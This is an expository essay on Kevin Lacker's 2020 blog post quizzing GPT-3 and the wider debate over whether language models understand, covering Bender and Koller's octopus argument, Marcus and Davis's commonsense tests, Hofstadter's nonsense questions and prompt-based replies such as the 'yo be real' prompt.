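# Kevin Lacker's "Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test" and the 2020 debate over whether language models understand

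## What Lacker asked GPT-3, and the argument the post entered

*Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* is a blog post that the software engineer Kevin Lacker published on 6 July 2020. It consists mostly of 48 questions that Lacker put to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, with the model's answers and his comments. A language model is a program trained to predict which text comes next. Many of the answers were good, but some were absurd, such as that a blade of grass has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Sceptics later cited the absurd answers as evidence that language models understand nothing, while other readers replied that Lacker had given the model the wrong text to start from.

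OpenAI first described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. MIT Technology Review (2020), in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, called it the most powerful language model ever, and the rest of the headline called it "completely mindless". On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta, which let approved users send the model a text and get back a continuation. The GPT-3 that Lacker used was a base model, which only continued text. Companies later trained such models further to follow instructions and act as assistants.

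To get an answer from a base model, the user has to write a prompt, a text whose natural continuation is the answer. The prompt usually starts with a few worked examples (a few-shot prompt). The choice of prompt strongly affects the continuation. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained that if the opening line introduces a speaker called Sarah who likes science, the model continues as Sarah and favours science, but if it introduces a Bob who thinks science is nonsense, the continuation dismisses it.

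Lacker is a programmer. His Hacker News profile lists graduate study at Berkeley somewhere between computational biology and AI, work on search algorithms at Google, and the founding of Parse, a company for building mobile apps, which Facebook bought in 2013. He opens his post by asking how close GPT-3 was to passing a Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge converses in writing with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) points out that Turing wanted the test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

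Lacker's test was looser than Turing's, and he presented it as informal. He had no human respondent for comparison, knew he was talking to a machine, and picked the questions as he went along.

### The prompt and the answers

Lacker began every session with OpenAI's default prompt for questions and answers. He stressed that it was the default to show that he had not picked it to prove a point. The prompt contained five questions and answers, all written by a human, about life expectancy in the United States, the president in 1955, that president's party, the president before George W. Bush, and the winner of baseball's 1995 World Series. Each question had a known answer, given in a full, confident sentence. Lacker then added his own question, and GPT-3 continued the text.

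At least some of the earlier exchange stayed in the prompt as a session went on, since one of Lacker's questions is "Why?" and another begins with "Then". An odd answer could therefore become part of the text the model was continuing. Lacker does not give the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, or say whether he ran any question more than once.

Lacker started with everyday questions. GPT-3 said its favourite animal was a dog because "dogs are loyal and friendly", and that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs. All seven answers in this batch would pass in conversation, and Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have assumed a human was producing them. He guessed that some web page in the training data mentions how many eyes a giraffe has. If so, the way to trip the model up was to ask about things too mundane for anyone to have written down,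 so he tried asking it to compare weights. GPT-3 got four out of five right, including that an elephant is heavier than a mouse and a car is heavier than a football player, but it said a pencil is heavier than a toaster.

He then asked about things "that no normal human would ever talk about". Among ordinary questions about giraffes and spiders, which GPT-3 answered correctly, he asked how many eyes his foot had (GPT-3 answered two), how many the sun had (one) and how many a blade of grass had (one). GPT-3 also answered nonsense questions, some with invented words. For "How do you sporgle a morgle?" it produced "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It answered that there are three bonks in a quoit and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker finished by asking whether the model understood these questions, and it answered that it did.

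GPT-3 did well on obscure facts. It placed Toledo in the northwest corner of Ohio and named Lasker as the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. Its only mistake in five questions was repeating an item in a list of a video game character's abilities. But it was just as confident on false-premise questions, which make sense but assume something untrue. The United States had no president before 1789, yet GPT-3 named William Penn, Richard Bennett, James I and Elizabeth I as president in 1700, 1650, 1620 and 1600 respectively. All four had governed some territory connected with the later United States at about the right time, and Lacker, who liked these answers, called them good guesses "in a sense". GPT-3 was also confident about the future, naming the New York Yankees as winners of the World Series in 2021, 2022 and 2023, none of which they won.

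A sensible person would have objected to fifteen of the questions, or answered "none" or "I don't know". Seven were nonsense, four were about early presidents and four were about future sport. GPT-3 gave a definite answer to all fifteen. This is the most striking pattern in the transcript, and also the one there is most reason to suspect the prompt caused, because all five example answers in the prompt were definite.

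The failures in arithmetic and logic look different. GPT-3 correctly named the numbers that come before 100, 123 and 1000, but it answered "nine thousand and ninety-nine" for 10,000 and "nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine" for a million. Both errors repeat the correct answer for 1000, "nine hundred and ninety-nine", with "hundred" replaced by "thousand" or "hundred thousand". GPT-3 seems to have extended a verbal pattern to numbers where it doesn't work, though five questions are little evidence.

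A similar gap appeared in programming. GPT-3 wrote correct one-line Ruby programs to reverse a list and to count the X's in a list. But when asked to reverse an actual list of eight numbers, it returned the right numbers in the wrong order, and it counted two X's in a list that had none.

The last set of questions concerned objects in a box. If a box holds a marble and a paper clip, and someone adds a pencil and removes the marble, a paper clip and a pencil remain. GPT-3 named only the paper clip. It got one of four such questions right, and each of its three wrong answers left out a pencil. Lacker compared this to a limited short-term memory and thought GPT-3 had trouble with more than one or two objects in a sentence.

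### What Lacker concluded

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was "quite impressive in some areas, and still clearly subhuman in others". He advised anyone judging a Turing test to ask some nonsense questions and see whether the reply is one a human would give. He wrote mainly for software engineers, and hoped that a better idea of the model's strengths and weaknesses would help them build products with it. He also saw that it was hard to know when to rely on the model, because it would answer anything.

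Lacker makes no argument about whether GPT-3 understands. He writes loosely of what it "knows", as most people did, but he explains its failures one at a time and in mechanical terms. He says it failed the toaster question because no web page was likely to compare toasters with pencils, and failed at arithmetic because, as far as he knew, no neural network could learn to add or multiply long numbers from examples alone. Later writers had to supply their own argument that mistakes such as giving grass an eye show that GPT-3 does not understand anything.

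In the archived text, under the heading "Additional Discussion", Lacker also warns that the model's behaviour "can change drastically with different prompts". He notes that his own prompt contained no nonsense questions and links to three demonstrations by other people of prompts that did better. One, by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, deals with nonsense questions. According to Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Cammarata's prompt was a Twitter reply to Lacker's post, so Lacker must have added at least that link after first publishing the post on 6 July.

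The archived copy has no date, so it is harder to say how much later the passage was added. A blogger writing as Quorten (2020) linked to Lacker's post in an entry of 29 July, marking the link with the previous day's date. The entry already argued that the example prompt had "over-constrained" the answers and that a different prompt let the model pass some of the same challenges. This suggests that the passage was up by then, but Quorten could have found the point elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the general warning about prompts was added with the links or was in the post from the start, so the first readers may have seen the answer about a blade of grass having an eye without that warning.

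### The argument already under way

The debate over whether language models understand began before Lacker's post. On 7 July 2020, a day after he published it, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller presented *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They had written it with earlier models in mind, chiefly GPT-2 and Google's BERT. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning.

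Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to convey or accomplish. Understanding means recovering i from e. In practice, a listener starts with the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same across uses, and then works out the intent from what they know about the speaker and the situation. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, without the intents or the world they concern. Bender and Koller therefore argue that the data holds too little signal for learning the relation, and that more text of the same kind would not help.

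They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns alone. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reuse a phrase from B's replies in similar-looking exchanges, like "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, stock phrases are no longer enough. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same plea, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

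The octopus goes undetected for as long as it does because A assumes that somebody meant something by each English sentence, and so makes sense of the messages. Readers do the same with GPT-3's better answers to Lacker. When GPT-3 names a dog as its favourite animal and praises the loyalty of dogs, the reader imagines someone who is fond of dogs, though nothing in the exchange shows that there is such a person.

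Bender and Koller's argument concerns training, so a transcript like Lacker's bears on it only indirectly. They hold that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they do not specify the test or when the system would fail it. GPT-3's answer that a blade of grass has one eye is the sort of mistake they would expect, but their thesis would have stood even if GPT-3 had answered "none". *To Dissect an Octopus* makes a related point about the bear scene, which it says illustrates what the octopus's training lacks and was not meant as a test.

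The opposing view starts from how hard it is to predict text well. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) dates from 28 May, more than a month before Lacker's post, though Branwen kept revising it. A network learning to add, for example, can begin by memorising sums, which at first is the easiest way to lower its error. But text from across the internet contains far more sums than a network could store. At some point a general procedure for adding takes less room than the growing table of examples and predicts better, so training favours the procedure. Branwen writes that the simplest model of arithmetic that predicts the data "just is arithmetic", and expects the same of other abilities as models and their training data grow.

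On this view, GPT-3's "nine thousand and ninety-nine" would be the output of a model that was not yet close enough to perfect prediction. That is possible, but the argument does not establish how large a model must be to get close enough. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a result about what perfect prediction would require gives no idea of when a real model will reach that point.

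A more direct objection to Bender and Koller is that text may contain more information about the world than they allow. They say that a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because it would never have seen one run. But programmers also write tests, lines stating that a certain function with a certain input must give a certain output. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that a model predicting the end of such a line in effect has to work out what the code does. Bender and Koller had conceded that tests offer "partial grounding", but insisted that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. The essay questions whether this would take much work. If that is right, the remaining question is how much contact with the world a learner needs on top of a very large amount of text, and the answer could be very little.

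The philosopher David Chalmers, writing in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues that July, thought that GPT-3's training was mindless, but that doing it really well required some capacities of general intelligence, and that the model showed glimmers of them. He left open whether GPT-3 understood language, since it never connected its words to perception or action. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense and 49% did not.

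### How the post spread

Lacker's post reached this argument quickly, mostly through other people's blogs and social media. Cammarata answered on Twitter, and Sabeti took up the nonsense questions from there. Before the end of July, Mind Matters (2020), a news and commentary site on natural and artificial intelligence, quoted Lacker on GPT-3's trouble with invalid questions, alongside a second post of his, from 23 July, in which the model failed to tell a joke. In an entry of 29 July, Quorten blamed the prompt for some of the failures in Lacker's transcript but called the bad arithmetic and list handling "obvious and undeniable weaknesses". Some people on discussion forums simply enjoyed the answers, especially the colonial presidents. Marcus and Davis (2020) published their own set of GPT-3 failures on 22 August, almost seven weeks after Lacker's questions began circulating.

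## The sceptical reading: fluent answers without understanding

Anyone who knows what an eye is and what grass is can tell that a blade of grass has no eyes, without studying botany or having read about it. So when GPT-3 answered that a blade of grass has one eye, sceptics concluded that it did not know what the words stood for. They thought it had learned which words tend to appear together, and that this was enough to produce a good English sentence with a number in the right place.

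The argument gets stronger when the answer about grass is compared with one a few lines earlier, where GPT-3 said in a sentence of the same form that a giraffe has two eyes. If it got the giraffe right because it knew about eyes, it should not have said that a blade of grass has any. A habit of completing the pattern "an X has N eyes" with a likely number would explain both answers, and in that case the correct one is no evidence of understanding either. An ordinary mistake, such as naming the wrong chess champion, is much weaker evidence against understanding because it shows only that a fact is missing, while counting the eyes on a blade of grass suggests a lack of the concepts themselves.

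One of Lacker's questions, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?", adapts a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless. GPT-3 answered that they are "the ideas of a sleep furiously", which isn't grammatical.

The inference also assumes that a system that knew better would have said so, and most of the later dispute is about this assumption. The transcript supports it a little. When Lacker asked whether any animals have three legs, GPT-3 said no, so the format did not rule out a denial. But "no" is a more obvious answer to a yes-or-no question than to "How many eyes?"

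### Lacker's answers as evidence

Within weeks of Lacker's post, the programmer and writer Jonathan Bartlett used the answers in it to warn readers against thinking that GPT-3 had "developed a model of the world". His article, *Built to Save Us from Evil AI, OpenAI Now Dupes Us* (2020), appeared in Mind Matters, a site belonging to the Walter Bradley Center, which says it approaches AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Bartlett contrasted GPT-3's correct answers about a giraffe's and a spider's eyes with its answers that gave eyes to a foot and a blade of grass. His main worry was that someone might build a product on GPT-3's arithmetic, which he took from Lacker's post to be sound up to three digits, and find out too late that it fails on longer numbers.

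Bartlett used Lacker's blade of grass example to illustrate a view he already held. He believed that no AI ever thinks and that GPT-3 was at its core "just a text-prediction engine".

A follow-up a week later, Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is "Mindblowing" If You Don't Question It Too Closely* (2020), quoted the colonial presidents and the counting errors. It credited them to Lacker's 23 July post, "Conversation with GPT-3", but they come from his 6 July post. It also said that GPT-3 had picked the presidents at random from well-known Western political figures of the era. That is hard to believe, because a random choice among famous people of 1650 would be unlikely to produce Richard Bennett, a little-known governor of colonial Virginia. GPT-3 had somehow connected the date, the place and the office. A sceptic can reply that these names and dates occur close together in the training text, so word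 association is enough. But then the associations already contain a good deal about who governed what, which makes it harder to distinguish knowing about words from knowing about the world.

Freethink's *The most impressive language generator yet* drew a milder conclusion from the failures it quoted. It used the toaster and the "sporgle" to show GPT-3's shortcomings and said that the model was not intelligent in a philosophical sense, but still expected it to be a powerful tool.

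The post reached academic philosophy that November in *GPT-3*, a commentary by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italia. Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) start with the example of a mowed lawn. Nobody can tell by looking at it whether a person or a robot mowed it. Similarly, they call a question irreversible if one cannot tell from the answer what kind of thing gave it. Sums, questions of fact and yes-or-no questions are all irreversible, even when the answer is wrong, since people get them wrong too. The answer to a reversible question does reveal its source, because answering it takes an understanding of the meaning and the context, and perhaps some experience of them. Their examples of reversible questions are how many feet fit in a shoe and what sorts of things one can do with a shoe.

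If they are right, much of Lacker's transcript is irrelevant to whether GPT-3 understands. Its knowledge of Toledo and Capablanca is not evidence either way, so questions like the one about the grass matter most. Floridi and Chiriatti hold that failing the Turing test disqualifies a machine from being intelligent but that passing would not qualify it, because machines increasingly solve problems without needing intelligence. Sensible answers to Lacker would therefore not have changed their minds. They say that GPT-3 writes "without any understanding" before they report any tests.

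Floridi and Chiriatti ran only a few tests of their own. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the solution of x + 40,000 = 100,000. By their own distinction, a sum is an irreversible question, so this error shows little more than a weakness in arithmetic. They then asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe. It produced a story in which a boy says he doesn't know, a man tells him "Ten", and the boy asks how many inches are in a yard. They called this irrelevant language and, in a footnote, referred readers to Lacker for a "more extended, and sometimes quite entertaining, analysis".

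The footnote pointed to better evidence than the shoe question. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to the commentary, notes that the prompt as printed ended in a stray closing quotation mark. On the web, such a mark usually belongs to a story or a news report, so a model predicting the next words would continue with dialogue, as GPT-3 did. The smaller GPT-2 also produced dialogue from the same prompt. When the prompt used the labels "Question" and "Answer" instead, GPT-2 replied "One" and attributed the remark to H. L. Mencken. Lacker's transcript doesn't have this problem because his prompt made it plain that an answer should come next, and GPT-3 gave one each time.

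### Ordinary stories with wrong endings

The best-known sceptical article of that summer was *GPT-3, Bloviator*, which MIT Technology Review published on 22 August 2020. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had already criticised GPT-2, wrote it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. The article used no nonsense questions. Marcus and Davis had no access to the model. By their account, OpenAI put off their repeated requests while giving journalists access. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who did have access, ran their tests for them.

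In most of these tests, GPT-3 had to continue the beginning of a short everyday story. In one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a defence lawyer due in court finds that his suit trousers are stained but that his bathing suit, a piece of French couture, is clean. In GPT-3's continuation, he decides to wear the bathing suit, and a bailiff shows him into the courtroom. In a third, the narrator says that their clothes are at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

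Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 added a death to the grape juice story because, in print, a death often follows sentences about someone drinking something despite being unable to smell it. An intelligent reader, they said, would ask whether grape juice is dangerous. They concluded that systems like GPT-3 "don't learn about the world" and learn only how people use words in relation to other words, a method they described as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting". In their view, GPT-3 might pick up correlations consistent with grape juice being a drink, but it never infers that it is one.

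Marcus and Davis also put their full results online, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), and these support the explanation better than the article does. They include the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the drinker ended up in hospital all three times. Marcus and Davis marked these as successes, which is fair for each answer on its own. Compared with the grape juice answer, though, they suggest that GPT-3 was continuing a familiar kind of story and that the drink itself had little effect, as with the giraffe and the grass.

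The claim that GPT-3 cuts and pastes is harder to defend. *Imitating Imitation* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, although only two of the 2,000 problems appeared with an answer in its training text. It had not copied the answers, but whatever it had learned was limited, since its accuracy on addition fell from about 80% with three digits to 25% with four.

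The tests cannot be used to estimate GPT-3's overall failure rate. Davis and Marcus wrote the stories to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled reasonably, without recording how many. Of the 157 continuations, they judged 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". Each run used either temperature 0 or a more random setting that Summers-Stay preferred. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022), which reports a rerun of the set on a newer version, puts the number of distinct examples at about 80.

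The article's main list gave six examples, all failures. The complete results, which it linked to, show that GPT-3 passed two of the six at the other setting, temperature 0. In a story about a dining table too wide for a doorway, the printed version had GPT-3 sawing the door in half, but in the other run it took the table apart. A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette drifted in print to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, while at temperature 0 the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. These two passes don't show that GPT-3 understood the situations, since someone who understands doorways wouldn't saw through the door in one of two attempts. But because the full results were mixed, the printed failures best support the article's more modest claim that GPT-3 is unreliable.

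There is no sign that Marcus and Davis drew on Lacker's post, though readers often group them with him. Neither their article nor their introduction to the full results mentions him. The links in the article's opening paragraphs, preserved in a copy the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the next day, go to other coverage of GPT-3. Lacker is also missing from the references of Davis's later paper *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023). Their examples had older sources. Marcus had already put the dry-cleaning question to GPT-2, and a story about a birthday present came from a 1972 doctoral thesis. On Hacker News, a reader connected the article to Lacker's post, which he offered as a demonstration of how to get GPT-3 to answer a question at all.

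The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Lacker's prompt showed GPT-3 that it should answer, but his nonsense questions had no good answer, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it could refuse. Marcus and Davis's stories mostly had sensible continuations, about well-documented things such as fruit juice, but nothing in them indicated that the writer wanted a sensible continuation rather than a funny or sinister one. No single excuse covers both sets of failures, so together they make a stronger sceptical case than either does alone.

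Mistakes that no person would make do not by themselves show that a model has no grasp of the world. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed Marcus's argument as saying that they do, because a system that could model the world would never make them. Alexander replied that people don't have world-models in that strict sense either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. If so, understanding comes in degrees, and a few absurd answers show that GPT-3 had less of it than people do, not that it had none.

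The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the tests on narrower grounds, in an exchange about whether future deep learning models with more parameters and more training examples would avoid such failures. He thought the tests suggested that human language does not work the way GPT-3 does. He also noted that a machine can match a human ability while working differently, just as an aeroplane flies without working like a bird. This version of the argument is much safer, because an answer no human would give is good evidence that whatever gave it is unlike a human. The grass and grape juice answers both show that much about GPT-3.

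### Nonsense questions again

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter returned to Lacker's technique in an *Economist* article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He printed nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, which answered all of them. According to its answers, the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, fried eggs typically ate toast and fruit for breakfast, and the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if someone dropped a grain of salt on it. It gave October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time.

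Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought people overrated it because they asked "easy slow pitches", questions whose answers were already in published text. Where no such text existed, as with salt and galaxies, he thought the model babbled at random, which exposed the lack of any concepts behind its better answers. For much the same reason, Lacker had looked for questions too odd to be on the internet.

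"At random" is too strong here, as it was for the presidents. A time of 18 hours and 33 minutes is about the right length for an endurance record, and toast and fruit are breakfast foods. GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer to each question but missed that the question was absurd. These answers fit a model that has learned how words go together, but producing them takes more than babbling.

Hofstadter argues mainly against machine consciousness, which is a separate question from understanding. He allows that networks able to see, hear and act in the world might one day form flexible concepts and recognise absurd questions. He does not mention Lacker, and nothing in the article shows that he or Bender knew of the post. He also does not say what text, if any, preceded the first question to GPT-3.

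## The reply that the prompt was at fault

A base model only continues a text, so its answers depend on what comes before the first question, and in Lacker's text that was nothing but confident answers. Anyone guessing the next line of such a page would expect another confident answer, whatever they thought about grass. On this account, "a blade of grass has one eye" was GPT-3's prediction of how the page would continue, so it is poor evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about grass.

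Earlier answers also affect later ones. Once the text contains an absurd answer, it looks more like a document in which silly questions get serious replies, so another absurd answer becomes more likely. Commenters on LessWrong raised this about Hofstadter's questions, and one compared GPT-3 to a student bluffing through an exam because the teacher seems to expect an answer. Lacker's transcript may show this effect. Asked how many eyes various things have, GPT-3 gave two for a foot just after giving two for a giraffe, and one for a blade of grass just after giving one for the sun. But between the foot and the sun it correctly gave eight for a spider, so it wasn't simply copying the last number.

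Nick Cammarata replied to Lacker on Twitter that GPT-3 is "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do" rather than aiming at the correct answer. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, by Arram Sabeti, quotes the reply. Cammarata therefore added a prelude to the prompt describing a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked how many bonks are in a quoit.

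Sabeti got the same reply and looked at the probabilities behind it. GPT-3 gave "yo" about 36% as the next piece of text and "A" about 18%. When he typed in the "A" himself, the model completed the answer with two bonks in a quoit, where Lacker had got three. The absurd answer was therefore still the second most likely. Cammarata told Sabeti that he hadn't tried many prompts and might just have been lucky.

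### What a failed prompt can show

Gwern Branwen called prompts like Cammarata's "uncertainty prompts", since they tell the model that it may reject a question or admit that it doesn't know. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), Branwen argued more generally that prompting can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because when one prompt fails, another might have worked. Sabeti drew the same lesson in *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), after slightly different prompts gave him stories of very different quality.

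Branwen compares this to an IQ test. A child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose, but it is hard to score very well by accident. Similarly, perhaps 4% of survey respondents will agree that lizard people rule the earth, and some will say they have had a fatal heart attack, but nobody concludes that these people don't understand English. Branwen therefore wants critics to try several prompts, check the sampling settings and look at where the answers go wrong before they claim that language models can't do something.

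Taken literally, the rule makes it impossible to show that GPT-3 lacks an ability, because there is always another prompt to try. Branwen's own test of parity (whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or odd number of ones) suggests a less extreme view. Branwen kept adding worked examples, but the probabilities of the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50. That doesn't prove that no prompt would work, but it is much better evidence of a missing ability than a single wrong answer. The other half of the rule, that a right answer shows knowledge, holds only if the model was unlikely to hit on the answer by luck.

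### Sabeti's test of the fix

To find out whether Cammarata had been lucky, Sabeti wrote a longer prompt with more examples of both sensible and nonsense questions. Two of the nonsense questions were Lacker's, one about sporgling a morgle, with the spelling slightly changed, and one about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen. He set the temperature to 0 and removed each question before asking the next, so no answer could influence a later one. He then counted how often GPT-3 correctly treated a question as sensible or nonsense.

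| Kind of question | Example | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can I jump to the moon? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What's Larry Page's Gmail password? | 5 of 10 |
| **All sensible questions** | | **29 of 36** |
| **Nonsense** | How much does red weigh? | **14 of 15** |

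The nonsense result is impressive mainly because of the extra questions Sabeti asked as a check. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked how many eyes a foot has and how many kidneys a pencil has, but it still answered that a chicken has two eyes, a spider eight, and a cow two kidneys. A model that only attached a likely number to "how many eyes" could not have told these questions apart, so the argument that one verbal habit explains the answers about both the giraffe and the blade of grass looks much weaker. The only nonsense question GPT-3 failed to reject was a request for the volume of a square, which Sabeti thought would fool many people too.

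GPT-3 did less well on the sensible questions than the total suggests. It at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both examples in his prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the question as a success when GPT-3 then answered it. GPT-3 called half of the unknowable questions nonsense, including what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. It made up answers to others, much as it had for Lacker, and named the Yankees as winners of the 2055 World Series. The prompt gave it no separate way to say that it didn't know.

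Sabeti's totals also don't reflect whether the answers were true. GPT-3 treated all six questions about physically impossible things as sensible, but got four of them wrong. It said that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that Sabeti could walk to Mars. The only yes-or-no example in the printed prompt had the answer "Yes", which may have biased GPT-3 toward "Yes", though it did say no to swallowing an elephant whole. The wrong answers are harder to excuse than the one about grass, because the questions make sense and GPT-3 could have just answered "No".

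Sabeti then reworded the nonsense examples from his prompt as sensible questions, and GPT-3 accepted only two of the eight. It gave the square root of 16 and advised practice when asked how to learn the piano. But it responded "yo be real" when asked how to spackle a wall, where people learn to play the piano, and why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Sabeti had picked the questions to resemble the nonsense as closely as possible, and kept rewording when one failed, so the result is not a fair estimate of how GPT-3 treats sensible questions in general. But it does show that GPT-3 had partly learned to reject particular words, such as "rainbows" and "Hawaii".

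### The same reply to other sceptics

When Marcus and Davis published their article that August, readers on Hacker News made the same complaint about its stories. One asked, in effect, why a story would mention that the lawyer's bathing suit is clean and stylish unless he is going to wear it. Another commenter replied that if GPT-3 really understood the world, the wording of the prompt wouldn't matter so much. Further down, someone wondered whether ending a prompt with words like "The answer is" would force GPT-3 to attempt an answer. In reply, a reader linked to Lacker's post, which sceptics had been quoting against GPT-3 for weeks, as an example of how to test the model properly by setting the text out as questions and answers.

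One commenter tried the question-and-answer layout on the story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's. GPT-3's output now stayed on the subject, but it wrongly placed the clothes "in the dryer". Another commenter gave GPT-3 Marcus and Davis's article up to the point where they begin to explain what was wrong with sawing a door in half, and had it continue. It would be hard to make the task much clearer, but the continuation listed "the saw is not a living room" among the faults.

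Marcus and Davis had expected the objection about prompts. In their MIT Technology Review article, they reported that GPT-3 gets the grape juice problem right if the prompt explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offers the answers "dangerous" and "safe". With two options, a guess would be right half the time, so this success is weak evidence for either side. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer, and accused optimists of treating any hint of success as proof that GPT-3 has the underlying ability.

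This is a strong argument against relying on GPT-3. Someone who doesn't already know whether a drink is safe can't choose between two prompts by checking which one gives the right answer. It is less convincing as an argument about understanding, because a model can have an ability that is hard to bring out. Marcus and Davis go further and say that GPT-3 has "only the dimmest sense" of what words mean. Sensitivity to wording doesn't establish that by itself, but it is some evidence for it, since a person who understands the question about grape juice can answer it in almost any wording.

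Sobieszek and Price, in *Playing Games with AIs* (2022), took up Floridi and Chiriatti's question about how many feet fit in a shoe. They compared the original method to that of a psychologist who searches the internet for her question and writes down whatever words come next, instead of asking anyone. *Imitating Imitation* had tried a question-and-answer layout only on GPT-2. When Sobieszek and Price used such a layout with GPT-3, the most likely continuation became "one".

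They also rejected the idea that only questions about meaning can reveal a machine. If a judge starts out thinking a human and a machine equally likely, then after an answer *A* the probability that a human gave it is

P(human | *A*) = P(*A* | human) / (P(*A* | human) + P(*A* | machine)).

An answer therefore helps a judge tell the machine from a person whenever the two give it at different rates. A judge can identify GPT-3 by mistakes that people don't make in sums with large numbers, or by correct answers to trivia that few people know.

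Sobieszek and Price said that clever prompting had since solved the problem of GPT-3 answering every nonsense question. "Solved" is too strong, given how many sensible questions Sabeti's prompt rejected. Elsewhere they were more cautious, accepting that finding a working prompt by trial and error shows that a connection exists in the model, but not that users can retrieve it reliably. They also argued that no prompt can make GPT-3 produce only true statements, because it is built to produce plausible text.

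### "Yo be real" in 2022

Hofstadter's *Economist* article set off the same argument again in June 2022. A LessWrong user, rictic, answered it with the post "Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense". rictic's prompt was a single instruction to answer questions about real events and say "yo be real" to nonsense. rictic flipped a coin before each question to choose between a real one and a nonsense one, ran the test once, and published the result. GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones. rictic used a newer version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, so the result can't show what Lacker's version would have done. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the prompt to his readers in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (2022).

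Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would also say "yo be real" to meaningful questions if they were odd enough. Davis (2022) noted that the phrase was ambiguous, since people might say it to a question that nobody could be expected to answer, as well as to nonsense. So he gave GPT-3 three options: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He included an example of each and published all of the roughly two dozen questions he asked with this prompt.

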